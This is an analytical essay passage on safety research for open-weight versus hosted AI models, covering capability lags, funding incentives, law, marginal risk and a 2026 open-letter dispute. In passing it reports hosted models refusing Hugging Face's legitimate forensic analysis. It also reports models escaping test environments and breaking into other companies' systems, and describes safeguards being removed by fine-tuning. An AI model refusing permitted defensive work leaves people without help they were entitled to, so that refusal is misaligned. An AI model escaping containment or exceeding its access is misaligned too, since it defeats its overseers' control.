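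Any count would also depend on what was counted. Academics routinely experiment on open-weight models because they can inspect and change them. The release of DeepSeek-R1, for example, let independent researchers study a model close to the frontier. François and colleagues mention Gemma Scope, a public set of tools for splitting the internal activity of Google's Gemma models into parts that people can interpret. They also note that some standard measures of a filter's accuracy require the probabilities behind its labels, which several hosted services don't provide.

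A study can use an open-weight model without helping anyone who runs one. A team that investigates how Llama represents a refusal, for example, may want to understand language models in general. Classifying papers by the model used would probably make open-weight models look like the centre of safety research, even though far fewer papers have results that people running these models could use.

Cooperative hosts may get the least attention. Casper and colleagues list 16 open problems, mostly about adversarial hosts. They sensibly leave out content filters, ordinary safety training and standard safety tests, because these tools aren't specific to open weights and a host can easily switch off a filter. But a school or clinic needs these tools. François and colleagues report on a November 2024 meeting where more than 45 specialists set nearly opposite priorities. These mostly concern cooperative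 hosts and include better content filters, safeguards for agents and shared safety infrastructure.

The claim that most safety research concerns hosted models is much easier to defend if it means that few researchers develop safeguards for models whose weights are controlled by whoever runs them. It is too broad if it refers to the models used in experiments.

### The most capable models are hosted

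New abilities, and the dangers that come with them, usually appear first in hosted models. Researchers measure the lag as the time between a closed model first reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model matching it.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index of general ability. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones on this index by an average of four months, or 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models* reports longer lags for particular skills. CAISI also found a longer lag when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026.

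| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | Best available, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Computer security | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI | Computer security | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | Computer security | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | Best tested | About 7 months |

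The two results for GLM-5.3 differ by two or three months, so no single figure deserves much trust. A large model does not necessarily have a short lag, since *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest closed models. Models that fit on an ordinary personal computer must be further behind, since the leading open-weight models generally need much larger machines.

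The lag appears to have shrunk. CFG cites a 2024 Epoch AI estimate that put it at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

All this justifies looking for new dangers in hosted models first, but not putting off work on local ones, because safeguards take longer to develop than open-weight models take to catch up with hosted ones. TAR was published in 2024, and two years later no tamper-resistant training has held up in outside tests without a large loss of ability. Suppose a new safeguard takes two years to develop and open-weight models trail hosted ones by six months. To have the safeguard ready in time, researchers would have to start 18 months before any hosted model had the dangerous ability. If they waited until a hosted model showed it, they would finish 18 months after people could download a model with the same ability.

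The emphasis on hosted models is probably partly historical. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk to other safety researchers, Casper (2025) says that current approaches to safety grew out of the problems of closed models. At the end of 2024, "frontier AI" usually meant a few closed systems from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. DeepSeek's R1 changed that in January 2025, and strong open-weight models have followed every few weeks. If this history does explain part of the emphasis, some of the imbalance will disappear as researchers finish old projects and choose new ones.

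### Traffic data and a place to put safeguards

A provider can also test a safeguard on real requests. Suppose it sends half its traffic through its old filter and half through a new one, to see whether the new one catches 95 per cent of harmful requests instead of 90 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5 per cent significance level, it needs about 435 harmful requests per filter. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, that means about 870,000 requests in total. A service with 10 million requests a day receives that many in about two hours, while a clinic with 1,000 a day would need more than two years. Both would also have to work out which requests were harmful.

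Once the provider knows which filter is better, it can install that filter for every user the same day, while a researcher who improves a filter for local models has to persuade each host to install it. François and colleagues note that most closed models already come with some built-in filtering, so researchers also have an existing system to improve.

These advantages explain why companies study filters and monitoring on their own services, but they explain much less about the choices of university researchers, who usually can't see a provider's traffic. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall for *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that some providers give special access to researchers who study defensive security, but academics who study offensive abilities find it much harder to get. Those academics have good reason to choose an open-weight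 model. Some of the most useful work for local hosts, such as testing whether compressed copies still refuse harmful requests, requires no traffic data.

### Who pays for the research

AI companies fund a lot of safety research and have a reason to protect the products they sell. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic still depend commercially on closed models, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). If such a model helps someone commit a crime, the provider may lose customers. A developer who gives away weights has less to lose, because the criminal may have used an altered copy that is hard to trace. François and colleagues say that reputation is often a main motive for safety work where regulation is unsettled, and this motive weakens when strangers can modify the product.

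Casper and colleagues also think private companies have limited incentives to develop robust safeguards for advanced open-weight models. They add that academics face high risks for little reward, since any safeguard they invent will resist only so much tampering. Some major open-weight developers don't consistently promise legal protection to people who test their models in good faith, and some put legal or technical obstacles in their way.

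Commercial interest is only part of the explanation, though. Anthropic sells only hosted models, but its work on filtering training data could help open-weight developers. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on modular training, which he thinks may make open-weight models safer. Public and non-profit money also supports research on open-weight models. The UK AI Security Institute and EleutherAI, neither of which sells a hosted model, worked on *Deep Ignorance*.

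Incentives better explain which local safeguards exist. A business that buys hardware to run a model may want a filter for its staff or customers, so NVIDIA and IBM have a reason to offer guard models. Few customers want to pay for a safeguard against their own tampering, which would mostly benefit strangers, such as potential victims of email scams. Economists would expect companies to underinvest in such a safeguard, which makes it a natural candidate for public funding.

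### Laws and company policies

The law only partly explains why companies neglect open-weight models, because some rules and guidance do cover them. In July 2025, the European Union published a voluntary Code of Practice to help developers of general-purpose models comply with its AI Act. According to CFG, the code advises developers of both open and closed models to take basic safety measures before release. Because nobody can easily monitor open-weight models after release, the code encourages their developers to concentrate on built-in safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to later users. These are the areas in which local models most need research. China's interim rules of 2023 also cover both kinds of model, but they deal mainly with matters such as content control, intellectual property and users' rights.

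The United States fits the explanation better. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, writes that the administration's voluntary safety review of new models apparently leaves out open-weight ones, although little is publicly known about the programme. His example is Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of a newer version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy argues that this is, if anything, a reason to test it more rigorously, since Meta won't be able to withdraw the copies.

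Companies' safety policies are voluntary and uneven. When CFG reviewed them in 2025, Meta had just released its most advanced open-weight models without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework. The French developer Mistral had published a method for moderating inputs but no broader tests of dangerous abilities.

A rule's requirements probably influence research more than whether it mentions open weights. A company that has to report misuse of its service needs monitoring tools, but one that only has to test a model before release can comply without studying tampering, unless the required tests cover it.

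### Safeguards that a host can remove

Some people consider safeguards for open-weight models futile because enough fine-tuning can undo any of them. MacCarthy describes this as a common argument against including open-weight models in safety reviews, since reviewers would test a model with safeguards and criminals would use a version without them.

He replies that people can also strip the safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning them or by distilling their answers into a new model. This is true but doesn't fully answer the argument, because a provider can still shut down a fine-tuned copy that it hosts, and a distilled model may be less capable than the original.

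A better reply is that removing a safeguard takes effort, and research can increase the effort required. Casper estimates that filtering training data made models about ten times as resistant to tampering as earlier methods applied after pre-training did. He is much less positive about those earlier methods, and describes the task there as reviving the field. The evidence therefore supports shifting work from those methods to data filtering rather than giving up on safeguards altogether.

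The argument also leaves out cooperative hosts, who want to keep their safeguards. Someone who believes no safeguard can ever stop an adversarial host should therefore do less research on tamper resistance and more on tests, filters and repairs for everyone else, which would still be research on local models.

### How much risk open weights add

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues raised a different doubt in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argue that people should judge open-weight models by their marginal risk, which is the risk they add to what closed models, search engines and other existing technology already make possible:

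marginal risk = expected harm with open weights − expected harm without them.

Suppose 1,000 people want help writing scam emails. If 700 would succeed with existing tools and 750 would succeed if they could also download a certain model, a perfect safeguard on that model would prevent at most 50 successes. If the numbers are usually like this, researchers may prevent more harm by working on email filters than on the model.

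Kapoor and colleagues concluded that there was too little research at the time to establish the marginal risk of open-weight models for many kinds of misuse. Casper and colleagues cite them and agree that nobody yet knows how much risk these models will add compared with closed ones.

How much running a model locally adds to the risk probably differs greatly between harms. The link is clearest for synthetic images of child sexual abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such images, is quoted by Casper as finding that offenders favour open-source models because they run offline on the offender's own device, with few opportunities for moderation. The evidence is much weaker for text-based harms, such as help with weapons. CFG wrote in 2025 that there had been no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned against treating this as proof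 of safety.

Marginal risk can also change quickly, as it did in the year between gpt-oss and GLM-5.3, so an assessment of one generation of models may be wrong for the next.

Uncertainty about the marginal risk of open-weight models is a reason to be careful about banning them. Researchers still need to study these models to find out how large the risk is.

### The case for concentrating on hosted models

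The best argument for concentrating on hosted models is that new dangers arise there first and a successful safeguard does the most good there. The worst incidents of 2026 support this argument. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used a combination of OpenAI models, and Fortune (2026) reports that at least one of those models was unreleased and more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Safeguards for downloaded models could not have prevented that attack. MacCarthy, who wants stricter oversight of open weights, accepts that closed models were behind some of the most disturbing cases. Researchers found that the open-weight Kimi K3 also escaped from its test environment, but it didn't break into anyone else's systems.

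Research on hosted models can also help local hosts. Data filtering works the same way whatever the developer later does with the weights, and an agent with too many permissions is dangerous on any computer. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including an agent's permissions and the isolated environment it runs in. A small organisation can copy many of these measures from a large provider.

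Account checks, central monitoring and patches don't carry over to models run on users' own hardware. Research limited to these methods may make the problem look closer to a solution than it is. For example, a company can show that its service blocks nearly all dangerous requests. That result is useful, but an open-weight model with the same abilities can appear a few months later without the block.

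How many people this affects depends on how many use open-weight models and how they use them. Hall cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten models that processed the most text on OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight. OpenRouter sells access to hosted models, so this ranking doesn't show that local use is common. It also excludes customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. The ranking does suggest that many open-weight models run on the servers of firms that didn't develop them. Those firms could use much of the existing research on hosted models if someone adapted it for companies with smaller safety teams.

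### The case for more work on local models

The strongest argument for studying locally run models is that they lag hosted ones only briefly and nobody can recall them after release. If open-weight models catch up in four to eight months, a safeguard that works only on hosted models keeps a dangerous ability from a determined attacker for about that long, though it may deter casual users for longer. A safeguard inside the weights protects every copy until someone removes it. Few developers report any work on such safeguards, so modest funding might also achieve more here than as a small addition to what large companies already spend.

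Tamper-resistant training may be neglected simply because it is hard. Given its poor record so far, there is a serious argument that money would do more good if spent on faster software updates or better defences against disease. The argument is much weaker for tampering evaluations and safety tests of compressed copies, which are affordable and already work reasonably well.

Hugging Face's response to its own breach shows why even a careful organisation may need a local model. To reconstruct the attack in July 2026, its staff used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). They first tried hosted frontier models, but the requests contained many real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked them because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to Fortune, Anthropic's Opus and Fable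 models refused a large part of the work.

The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own infrastructure and finished in hours work that usually takes days. The attackers' data, including the passwords and keys in it, never left the company's systems. Hugging Face now advises other organisations to have a capable local model checked and ready before an incident. Few of them could check a model well without better tools and published tests, so following this advice requires research that is scarce.

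The case doesn't show that safeguards on hosted models are a mistake, as Hugging Face itself says. A provider could reduce such refusals by verifying defenders in advance and giving them fewer restrictions. But that would not have kept the data inside Hugging Face, and an organisation that hadn't registered beforehand might have to wait for approval during an attack.

### The open letter of July 2026

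Eight days after Hugging Face's disclosure, a group of technology companies published an open letter urging the United States not to restrict open-weight models. Ergocun (2026), in *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models*, counted 25 signatories on the first day. The number had risen to 77 when Anthropic replied on 27 July, according to PPC Land, and to more than 270 by 3 August. The full text is in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

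The signatories accept that a developer loses control of weights after release and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they suggest that openness may be one of the most important routes to safety, because many researchers can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. They say closed models can fail in ways that outsiders don't notice. They ask policymakers to give researchers more access to computing power and to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks.

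The letter's signatories don't promise to pay for any of this research. Five of the ten developers in the survey by Casper and colleagues signed it: Google, IBM, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI. Of these, only OpenAI had reported a tampering evaluation, and none had reported tamper-resistant training. Openness lets outsiders develop safeguards, but the safeguards help only if someone funds the work and developers use the results.

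Anthropic replied that it had never called for a ban on open-weight models. Amodei agrees with much of the letter, but not with its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worries most about biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to produce and distribute.

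The history of TAR supports both sides of the argument about safeguards. Outside researchers found its faults quickly because they could download the protected model, much as the signatories would predict. But its creators could fix them only by publishing a corrected version, and anyone with the old copy could keep it. Hugging Face's experience is one good example in favour of the letter's position on attack and defence, but it is weak evidence about biology, where defenders can't simply install an update.

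Both sides also have money at stake. *Cui Bono*, a newsletter article about the dispute, points out that Anthropic's proposals to limit chip exports and large-scale distillation would protect its investment in closed models. Many signatories sell the chips, cloud services and software that companies need to run open ones. These financial interests are a reason to check both sides' claims, but not to assume they are wrong.

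Amodei proposes mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and says that testing should determine whether open weights add risk. For open-weight models, the result would depend on whether the testers tried to remove the safeguards. Casper and colleagues found no standard procedure for removing them. Until researchers agree on one, a model could pass a mandatory test because of refusals that anyone hosting it can remove.
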